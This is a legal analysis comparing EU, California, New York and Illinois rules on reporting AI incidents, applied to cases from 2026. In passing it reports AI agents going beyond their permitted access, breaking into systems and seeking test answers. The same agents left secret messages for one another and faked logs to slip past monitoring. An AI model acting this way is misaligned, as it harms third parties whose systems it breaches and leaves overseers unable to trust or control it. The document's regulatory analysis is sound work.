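Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

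### What "without undue delay" means

Article 55 requires a provider to track, document and report "without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). It sets no deadline in hours or days. Taken alone, "without undue delay" would be as open to dispute as "rapidly" in the Australian announcement.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code prepared by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, accepted it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The code's Safety and Security chapter sets four deadlines for a first report. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, summarises them.

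| Result of the model's involvement | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cyber security breach, including cyberattacks and the removal of model weights from secure storage | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

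The reporting period starts when the company knows, or suspects "with reasonable likelihood", that its model was involved. If staff read about a hospital's computer failure in the news, the period does not start until they know or suspect such a connection with their model. The Code allows later reports in "exceptional circumstances" but does not define them.

Signatories have to report an incident only once they become aware of it, so the Code also requires them to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users and companies that build on their models about any direct channels for reporting problems. These measures are better suited to finding harm that someone has noticed than an intrusion that neither the victim nor the developer has detected.

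### The first report and the later ones

In the first report, the company must provide the following, as far as it knows:

1. when the incident started and ended, or its best estimate
2. the harm and who suffered it
3. the chain of events that led to the incident
4. the model involved
5. the material available to show the model's involvement
6. what the company has done or intends to do
7. what it recommends that the authorities do

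The company can leave gaps as long as it records them. It can also leave two harder subjects for later. One is a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. The other is any related pattern the company found while monitoring its models, which may include data on near misses.

Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an updated report at least every four weeks. It must send a final report with all the required information within 60 days after that. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the company has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks.

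For example, a developer might learn on 2 March that its model had caused a serious cyber security breach at a hospital group. The first report would be due by 7 March. If the developer sent it that day, an update would be due by 4 April. If the developer resolved the incident on 20 April, the final report would be due by 19 June, more than three months after it learned of the breach.

Companies have no deadline for resolving an incident, so a slow company could keep sending updates without submitting the final report. The AI Office would still know about the incident and could ask questions.

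A company can combine similar incidents that occur within the reporting period into one report, provided it meets the deadlines for the earliest incident. It must keep its records for at least five years.

The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. According to act legal, one would expect the form to have a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Officials handling several incidents at once would want to know which version they were reading.

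### Does a cyber security breach have to cause harm?

The Code's five-day category is the most relevant to intrusions by AI agents, but it has the least secure legal basis. A serious cyber security breach is not one of the four harms listed in Article 3(49), and under the Code's glossary the Act's definitions override any competing interpretation. A company could therefore argue that a breach must be reported only if it also leads to one of those harms, such as a death or irreversible disruption.

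On this reading, the five-day deadline would still have some purpose, because it would require faster notice of a cyberattack that seriously damaged property, which otherwise falls under the 15-day limit. But it would hardly ever apply to stolen weights, because any harm may come much later. The Code, however, expressly includes the removal of weights by the model itself or by an unauthorised person.

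The broader reading, under which a serious breach is reportable in itself, therefore fits the Code better. The Commission's view that Article 3(49) defines "serious incident" only for AI systems partly supports this reading. It is still unsafe to treat the question as settled, because a voluntary code can't extend the Act.

The Code gives near misses a smaller role. A signatory must reassess its safety framework if near misses suggest that the risks from its models are no longer acceptable, and near misses can also be a reason to update its report on a model (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). Signatories submit both documents to the AI Office, so officials may eventually learn of some near misses, but not within days.

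### Who signed, and what other companies must show

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including the Safety and Security chapter: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. Many of these are small, and in practice the chapter affects only companies that have models with systemic risk.

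xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the Safety and Security chapter alone. It therefore accepted the incident deadlines but must show by other means that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta is not on the list, and neither is the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

A company that has not signed the Code is still subject to Article 55 if its model qualifies. It must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance, and the Commission expects it to submit a report on how it intends to comply. An obvious approach is to match each measure in the Code with one of its own. The company would not have promised to report a cyberattack within five days, but it might struggle to explain why taking a month was not an undue delay when its main competitors had accepted five days.

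### Article 73 and high-risk systems

Article 73 covers AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, which fall into two groups. The first, listed in Annex III, includes systems for employment, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services. The second is AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices.

Unlike Article 55, Article 73 contains its own deadlines. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The European Commission's *Article 73*, an online copy of the text, also gives the latest permissible times after the provider becomes aware of the incident:

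- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", broadly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for any other serious incident

Where applicable, the reporting deadline can also run from when the deployer, the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The Commission's draft would have deployers tell the provider within 24 hours of identifying a serious incident. If the provider did not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer would have to take over the provider's reporting obligations. A hospital or an employer often sees the harm before the software company does, so this could save a good deal of time.

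As under the Code, the provider can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect later study of the causes. This rule could also be useful for AI models, because a developer that immediately retrains a misbehaving model may destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. The national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must immediately notify the Commission of the incident.

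Article 73 is narrower for providers that must already make equivalent reports under other laws. For their Annex III systems, it covers only infringements of fundamental rights. NIS2, the EU's main cyber security law, already requires operators of essential services to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. In an example from the Commission's draft, an AI system rations electricity using a stand-in for household income and repeatedly cuts power to poorer areas. The provider would still have to report the discrimination under Article 73.

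### When Article 73 starts to matter

Article 73 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments the EU published on 24 July, postponed the rules that Article 73 depends on. Those rules will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 (Future of Privacy Forum).

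The amendments postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do, but not Article 73, which is in a different chapter. Article 73 seems to have no practical effect until those rules apply, because until then no system legally counts as high-risk. A company that wanted to prepare would have little official help, because by the time of the amendments the Commission had published only the draft of guidance that was due by August 2025.

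The Omnibus delayed the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, but it did not change the date for Article 55, which requires frontier AI companies to report incidents.

### Enforcement powers and fines

Article 55 was binding from the start, but the Commission could not enforce it for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Act gives power over general-purpose models only to the Commission, not to national authorities.

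The maximum fine for a provider of such a model is 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. For high-risk systems, member states set the penalties within the Act's limits.

A recall could cost a company more than a fine. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying at a press briefing on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Officials would find it hard to justify such a measure for one late report, but the threat is more credible against a company that repeatedly loses control of its models. The Commission has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

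### Reports filed so far

The Commission has publicly confirmed one incident report from OpenAI. Regnier said on 7 September that the Commission had received the report, which concerns DSEwiki, a German-language website for programmers that anyone can edit. OpenAI's agents left about 18,000 messages there, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) dates the incident to May and says thousands of agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of the site.

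OpenAI probably did not have to file it. As Hennis observed, nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and filling a little-used wiki with agents' messages falls far short of serious harm to property. The Code's deadline for cyberattacks may not apply either, because the site let anyone edit its pages. Constantin (2026) also concluded in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the Code has no deadline for this kind of event.

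OpenAI may have reported anyway because it had just promised to disclose more, and a refusal would have looked bad. The Code also makes reporting less risky by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compared this with EU data protection law, under which notifying a breach does not automatically lead to a penalty, but questioned whether the principle would hold in practice.

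Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported promptly. According to Hennis, the Commission disclosed neither the report's date nor the article under which OpenAI filed it. Hennis also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders knew of the episode for weeks before speaking publicly, though they may have told the Commission privately before then.

OpenAI did not file a formal report about another incident, "RubyGems". A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv presented the lack of a report as a failure to follow the rules, but that depends on whether the incident was serious enough to require one. Informal contact gives officials some information, but it doesn't commit the company to include everything the Code requires in a report or to send updates on the Code's schedule.

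## What must be reported under US state frontier-model laws, and how quickly?

California requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. From 1 January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours. Illinois has also enacted a law that includes incident reporting. California and New York use nearly the same definition of an incident, which leaves out most events that do not kill or injure anyone.

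### Who has to report in California

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU presumes systemic risk at a tenth of that level, so some models fall under the European rules but not the Californian ones.

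A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above US$500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework, but every frontier developer must report incidents. The Act allows fines only against large developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would break the law but could not be fined under the Act.

The Act encourages but does not require reports for less powerful models. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told state legislators on 10 August 2026 that one of the models in the company's recent incidents was not a frontier model. Guru also raised the question of lowering the threshold, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and annually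 after that, whether to update the definitions, but changing them would take a new law.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Does someone have to be hurt? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of a frontier model's weights | Yes, the incident must result in death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | There must be harm, probably on a very large scale |
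| Loss of control of a frontier model | Yes, it must cause death or bodily injury |
| A model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | No, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than US$1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

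- giving expert-level help to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The Act does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage. It also excludes the risk from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form.

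The second kind of incident is the hardest to interpret. Suppose a model launches a cyberattack that could have caused US$2 billion in damage, but engineers stop it after it has caused US$3 million. On the natural reading, the catastrophe never materialised and the developer has nothing to report. A company deciding whether to report would probably choose that reading, although a lawyer could argue for a wider one because the definition of an incident does not repeat the figures and the Act requires courts to interpret it liberally.

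California's rule on model weights is also narrow, because developers have to report a theft only if someone is hurt. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, gives developers five days to report that weights have been taken.

SB 53's whistleblower rules use a slightly wider definition, which also counts a theft of weights that damages property, but this does not extend the company's duty to report. The rules protect employees who work on these risks if they reasonably believe that their company has broken the Act, for example by concealing a reportable incident, and tell the state's Attorney General.

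### Did the Hugging Face attack count?

Only the deception category clearly requires no harm, and officials may have dismissed it too quickly after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability with their usual safety filters switched off. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in an internal service and moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet. They then used stolen credentials and other methods to enter Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the test answers.

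Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), told the August hearing that the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold. KQED had reached the same conclusion in July, writing that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The statute does not fully support either of KQED's reasons. The deception category does not require an injury, and the exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so deception that the models came up with on their own during the test could still count.

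There is some evidence of such deception. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that investigators from the research organisation METR found the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. Faking a log looks very much like deception aimed at a developer's monitoring, but to be sure, one would need to know what the agents were trying to hide, and from whom.

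The remaining test is whether the deception showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Cal OES could reasonably decide that it did not, because the agents were looking for test answers and hurt nobody. It could also reasonably conclude that a catastrophic cyberattack is more likely when hundreds of agents cooperate in a break-in and falsify records of what they did. Snow's answer, given before the investigators published their findings in late August, made the case seem clearer than it is.

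State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, Mission Local reported. In September, a Cal OES spokesperson defended the narrower SB 53, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to require a report each time an AI company has a cyber security incident.

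### Deadlines and contents of a report in California

The 15 days run from when the developer discovers the critical safety incident. SB 53 does not define discovery or mention suspicion. Most of the incident categories require harm, so the period may start well after the technical failure. If a developer lost control of a model in January and learned on 2 March that it had injured someone, the report would probably be due on 17 March.

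If a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. This could be the police or a public safety agency, for example, and need not be Cal OES. The Act is unclear on whether this early warning replaces the 15-day report, so a careful company would send both.

The report itself can be very short. Cal OES's form has to ask for:

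1. the date of the incident
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
3. a "short and plain statement" describing it
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

The fourth item confirms that the duty also covers unreleased models. Under California's reporting rules, a developer that learns more later may file an amended report but does not have to, even if the incident was fatal and the first report was only a paragraph long. This is much weaker than the EU's Code of Practice, which requires regular updates and a final report analysing the cause.

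Members of the public can report incidents too. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review the public's. Both groups report through the secure portal described on *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, Cal OES's page for the state's cyber security coordination centre.

### Confidentiality, public summaries and fines

Incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and competitors can't obtain them with a records request. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cyber security and national security.

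This protects a report from publication, but SB 53 has no equivalent of Australia's Limited Use protection. Nothing in the law stops the Attorney General from using a company's report against it in a case about the incident.

The public will see only anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents Cal OES has reviewed, in a yearly report it must produce from 1 January 2027. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the state's online record of this requirement, lists the first report as due that day. Anonymity will be hard to maintain if a report covers only one or two incidents, since so few companies train models of this size.

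A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to US$1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company the size of OpenAI, this is a trivial amount and far below the EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover. Bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably harm the company more than the penalty.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

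SB 53 also requires large developers to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. For example, a company that lets an unreleased model write code and run experiments on the company's network might assess whether the model could get round its oversight. The company would have to send the state a summary of that assessment even if the model had done nothing wrong.

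Companies must send the summaries every three months by default, but can choose another "reasonable schedule" if they tell Cal OES in writing. Cal OES must keep the summaries confidential and restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. Snow told the hearing that the summaries would help the state identify patterns of risk that attackers might exploit.

These summaries cover risks, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The state could learn more about unreleased models from them than from incident reports, because the definition of an incident is so narrow. A summary might include a near miss if it changed the company's assessment, but the company writes both documents, and the Act does not require it to list near misses. A summary every three months is also far too slow to warn of an intrusion.

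### What companies have filed, and what California has enforced

California has not publicly confirmed receiving any critical safety incident reports. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked Snow whether any had come through the portal. Snow gave no number but said Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents. Companies may have filed reports in confidence, and the first yearly summary should help show whether they did.

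Snow said the state had learned of the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta through "voluntary public disclosure, not a reporting obligation". Anthropic had found its three cases by searching about 141,000 test logs after it heard about OpenAI's. Cal OES then briefed developers on what SB 53 requires, which suggests that officials were not confident the companies already knew.

Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying with the Act, and thought the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more useful than what the state would get under it. That is a serious criticism of a reporting law, but voluntary disclosure depends on companies being willing, and OpenAI was willing only up to a point. According to Mission Local, the METR researchers agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem.

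No fine for an unreported incident is publicly known, and enforcement has so far come through other routes. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 17 November, AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that Bonta had sued the company, accusing it of deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could endanger the public. The alleged conduct might also breach SB 53, which prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but that is a separate violation from failing to report an incident.

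A watchdog group, the Midas Project, has accused OpenAI of breaking the Act by releasing models without risk assessments it had committed to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). That allegation also concerns the Act's publication rules, not incident reporting.

Pressure to widen the law is growing. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters (*Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). On 18 November, his office announced what it called next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading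 AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). However, a governor's order can't rewrite a statute, so the four categories stay the same until the Legislature changes them.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, supports SB 53's general approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. The report also says that California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. This is a large gap because the government's checks depend on that information.

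### New York's RAISE Act

New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) after the governor first signed it, so older articles may describe duties that are no longer in it. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the original bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators pass agreed amendments, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed those amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

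The amendments brought New York's law much closer to California's. Both states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk and require the same four pieces of information about an incident, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The four kinds of critical safety incident, as described in the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, also match. New York therefore shares California's main weakness, because a faster deadline does not help when an event falls outside the definition and need not be reported.

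| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Usual recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| First yearly report by the state | Due 1 January 2027 | 2028 |

When New York Governor Kathy Hochul announced the agreement in December 2025, her office counted the 72 hours from when a company determines that an incident has occurred. The bill legislators passed that June would have started the 72 hours earlier, when a company had facts giving it a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. This difference could easily matter more than the 12 days between New York's deadline and California's, because a company can spend weeks reaching a determination. A developer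 preparing for January should check which starting point the final text uses before relying on the 72-hour figure.

The new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and can make rules, so New York can adjust the details without new legislation. SB 53 gives Cal OES a much narrower power, to make regulations that recognise equivalent federal rules. New York will also charge large developers to fund its oversight, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A dedicated office with its own income may be better able to follow up reports than an emergency agency that also handles fires and earthquakes.

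New York's law is weaker in other respects. It has no whistleblower protections of its own, and legislators dropped the outside audits that earlier drafts included. According to MultiState, they also limited the law to frontier models developed or operated in New York and exempted academic research.

Both the new office and New York's Attorney General can enforce parts of the law against large developers. The December announcement put the maximum penalty at US$1 million for a first violation and US$3 million for later ones, well below the original proposal. A repeat offender could pay more per violation than in California, though the amount would still be minor for a frontier AI company.

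### Illinois

Illinois has also enacted frontier-model legislation that covers transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Snow told the August hearing that the New York and Illinois laws were "very similar" to SB 53, but New York's reporting deadline is one-fifth as long as California's, so Illinois's may also differ.

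A company that operates in all three states may have to notify each one about the same event. Because the states' definitions are similar, the company can decide once whether an incident qualifies. It would probably work to the shortest deadline and send much the same report to every state. For example, if it learned of an incident on 2 March and determined that day that the incident qualified, its report would be due by 5 March in New York and by 17 March in California, and it would gain little by delaying the California report.

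### Has federal law displaced the state laws?

Neither Congress nor a court is known to have displaced or suspended any of the three laws. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and California officials were still applying SB 53 in the autumn of 2026.

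A future federal law could change these requirements, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by September, according to Mission Local, and the June House bill on incident reporting was only a proposal. Some members of Congress from California, including Ro Khanna, still argue that the federal government should regulate these risks instead of the states.

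SB 53 also allows Cal OES to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer could then satisfy California's reporting rules by declaring that it will follow the federal standard and meeting it, even if that standard does not require a report to the state. Failing to meet the federal standard after making that declaration would violate SB 53. According to Davis Polk, New York's office can also approve federal rules as an alternative.

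### The White House Accord

AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September 2026, but it is voluntary and does not replace any state reporting duty. Duball described the framework as "self-regulatory" in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* and noted that formal investigations of the companies were increasing at the same time.

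It is unclear whether the Accord includes a commitment to report incidents. The published deadlines are for other measures. Six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to a Reuters report of 3 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. An auditor might well find an incident that a company had kept quiet, but that would not necessarily lead to any government being notified.

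A company that broke a promise to report would not owe a fine under SB 53 or the RAISE Act unless it had also missed a report that one of those laws required. It could use the Accord as a substitute for reporting to California only if Cal OES treated the Accord as a federal guidance document, found its reporting standards at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and adopted a regulation to designate it.

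## Would each regime have caught the Medicare incident, and by when?

California's law did not require OpenAI to report the Medicare access, and New York's would not have either. The EU's rules may have required a report by 17 August 2026, more than three weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia, but that depends on disputed points of law. An Australian duty limited to actual harm would probably not have required a report. A duty covering misaligned behaviour would have required one if it applied to unreleased models, but the government has not set a reporting deadline.

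The New York and Australian examples are hypothetical, because only the EU and Californian rules were in force in June 2026.

According to EconoTimes, OpenAI asked an unreleased model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model broke into the portal's server, but nobody was hurt and OpenAI found no evidence that the model accessed personal information.

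OpenAI knew of the access by 12 August, because its security team had documented it by then. It emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September. If OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, as Information Age's reporting suggests, every deadline counted from discovery falls one day earlier.

| Regime | Who it covers | Reportable event | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
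|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 with the Code | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, defined by harm; the Code adds serious cyber security breaches | Knowing or reasonably suspecting that the model was involved | 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Critical safety incidents, most of which require death, injury or catastrophic harm | Discovery | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services | US$1 million per violation, for large developers only |
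| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Developers of frontier models developed or operated in New York | Nearly the same as California | Determination that an incident occurred, according to the Governor's office in 2025 | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent danger to life | New office in the Department of Financial Services | US$1 million, then US$3 million for later violations |
| Australia (planned) | Frontier AI companies; legal test undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided; ministers have said "rapidly" | Undecided; ministers have said "the Australian government" | Undecided; ministers have said "significant" |

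### California and New York

OpenAI is a frontier developer under SB 53, which covers internal models as well as released ones. The law's incident categories concern frontier models, however, and it is less certain that this model was trained with enough computation to qualify. OpenAI is not known to have disclosed how much it used.

The event falls outside all four of SB 53's categories, whatever the model's size. Nobody stole the model's weights, no catastrophe occurred, and no loss of control killed or injured anyone. The fourth category, deception, is the only one that clearly requires no harm, but it covers deception that a model uses against its own developer. The model got round Services Australia's access controls. Nothing public suggests that it hid its conduct from OpenAI, which found the access in its own records.

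On the published facts, OpenAI therefore had no duty to report to California. That would change only if unpublished logs showed that the model had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. In that case, the 15-day reporting period would have run from 12 August to 27 August, ending 14 days before the email.

New York uses nearly the same definition, so its law would not have required a report either. If the incident had qualified, a 72-hour deadline counted from 12 August would have fallen on 15 August, 26 days before the email. OpenAI could have argued for a later deadline, perhaps 13 September, if the period ran from when it determined that an incident had occurred.

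### Did the access count as a serious incident in the EU?

Article 55 already applied in June, and the Commission could impose fines from 2 August, so an unlawful delay after 12 August could have led to a fine.

Under the Act's definition, the incident probably would not have to be reported. The access caused no death, injury or known disruption to infrastructure. There is no sign that it infringed EU rights law, and a small test file does not amount to serious harm to property. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined. The vagueness matters in borderline cases, but the known facts here fall well short of all four harms.

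The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, is more demanding. It gives companies five days to report a serious cyber security breach, including a cyberattack. Counting from 12 August, the deadline would have been 17 August, so a report sent on 10 September would have been 24 days late. The period begins once a company reasonably suspects its model's involvement, and OpenAI found this incident by reading its own model's records, so it would have had little room to argue for a later start.

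The Medicare access fits the five-day category better than the German wiki incident does, because the model ran commands on a government server without permission, whereas anyone could edit the wiki.

OpenAI could still reasonably argue that the breach was not serious, since the model was looking for statistics and apparently took nothing sensitive. It would also have reason to argue that a voluntary code can't make a breach reportable when the breach causes none of the harms listed in the Act. If either argument succeeded, the 17 August deadline would not apply.

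OpenAI's conduct elsewhere suggests it interprets the duty fairly narrowly. According to Euractiv, OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack but filed no formal report on RubyGems, an online software registry that its agents used in May. Independent researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there, but OpenAI said it could not confirm this.

The AI Office might have learned of the Medicare access indirectly, through the Hugging Face report. Under the Code, a company's follow-up reports must eventually include related patterns it finds while monitoring its models. OpenAI found the Medicare access during a search prompted by Hugging Face, so it could fairly have been expected to mention the access in an update to that report. But the access would then have been one item in a longer investigation, with no five-day deadline of its own.

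### Did Article 55 cover an unreleased model?

The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. OpenAI was using the Medicare model for training and evaluation, so the exclusion seems to apply on a plain reading.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, takes that view of the summer's other incidents. "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity," he told Euronews, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

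The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It said that duties on advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). This makes practical sense because a developer that started managing risks only on release day would be too late to prevent accidents during testing.

The lifecycle argument works best for a model that eventually goes on sale. If OpenAI later released a version of the Medicare model in Europe, the Commission could treat the June access as part of its lifecycle. If OpenAI abandoned the model without putting it on the market, Scannell's reading would be much harder to rebut.

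Some lawyers think that even a permanently internal model can be covered. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warned companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act. The Act's preamble gives this view some support. It exempts purely internal uses of a company's own model if they are not essential to providing a product or service and do not affect people's rights, which implies that other internal uses may count. Training and testing are arguably essential to OpenAI's products, but the same argument would apply to almost any developer and would leave the research exclusion covering very little.

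The exclusion might also not apply because it does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and OpenAI had sent the model to do research on live websites. But in the Act, that kind of testing means trials of an AI system in its intended use, carried out to check that it meets the rules. An internal training run is not obviously such a trial.

According to Bot Mutiny, an anonymous Commission official offered a compromise in a comment to Euronews. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission reportedly compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. Hugging Face meets the EU market condition because it has customers there.

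The Medicare incident probably does not meet the official's test. The portal is an Australian government website that publishes Australian statistics, and there is no known effect on the EU market. The model also did not exactly escape, since OpenAI had given it internet access for the task. The exclusion itself does not clearly contain the official's test either, because it depends on whether the developer has released the model, not on where the damage occurs.

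The Commission therefore probably would not have penalised OpenAI over the Medicare access, even if OpenAI technically owed it a report. Whether OpenAI owed one is still an open legal question. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing. Gori described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a product reaches the market.

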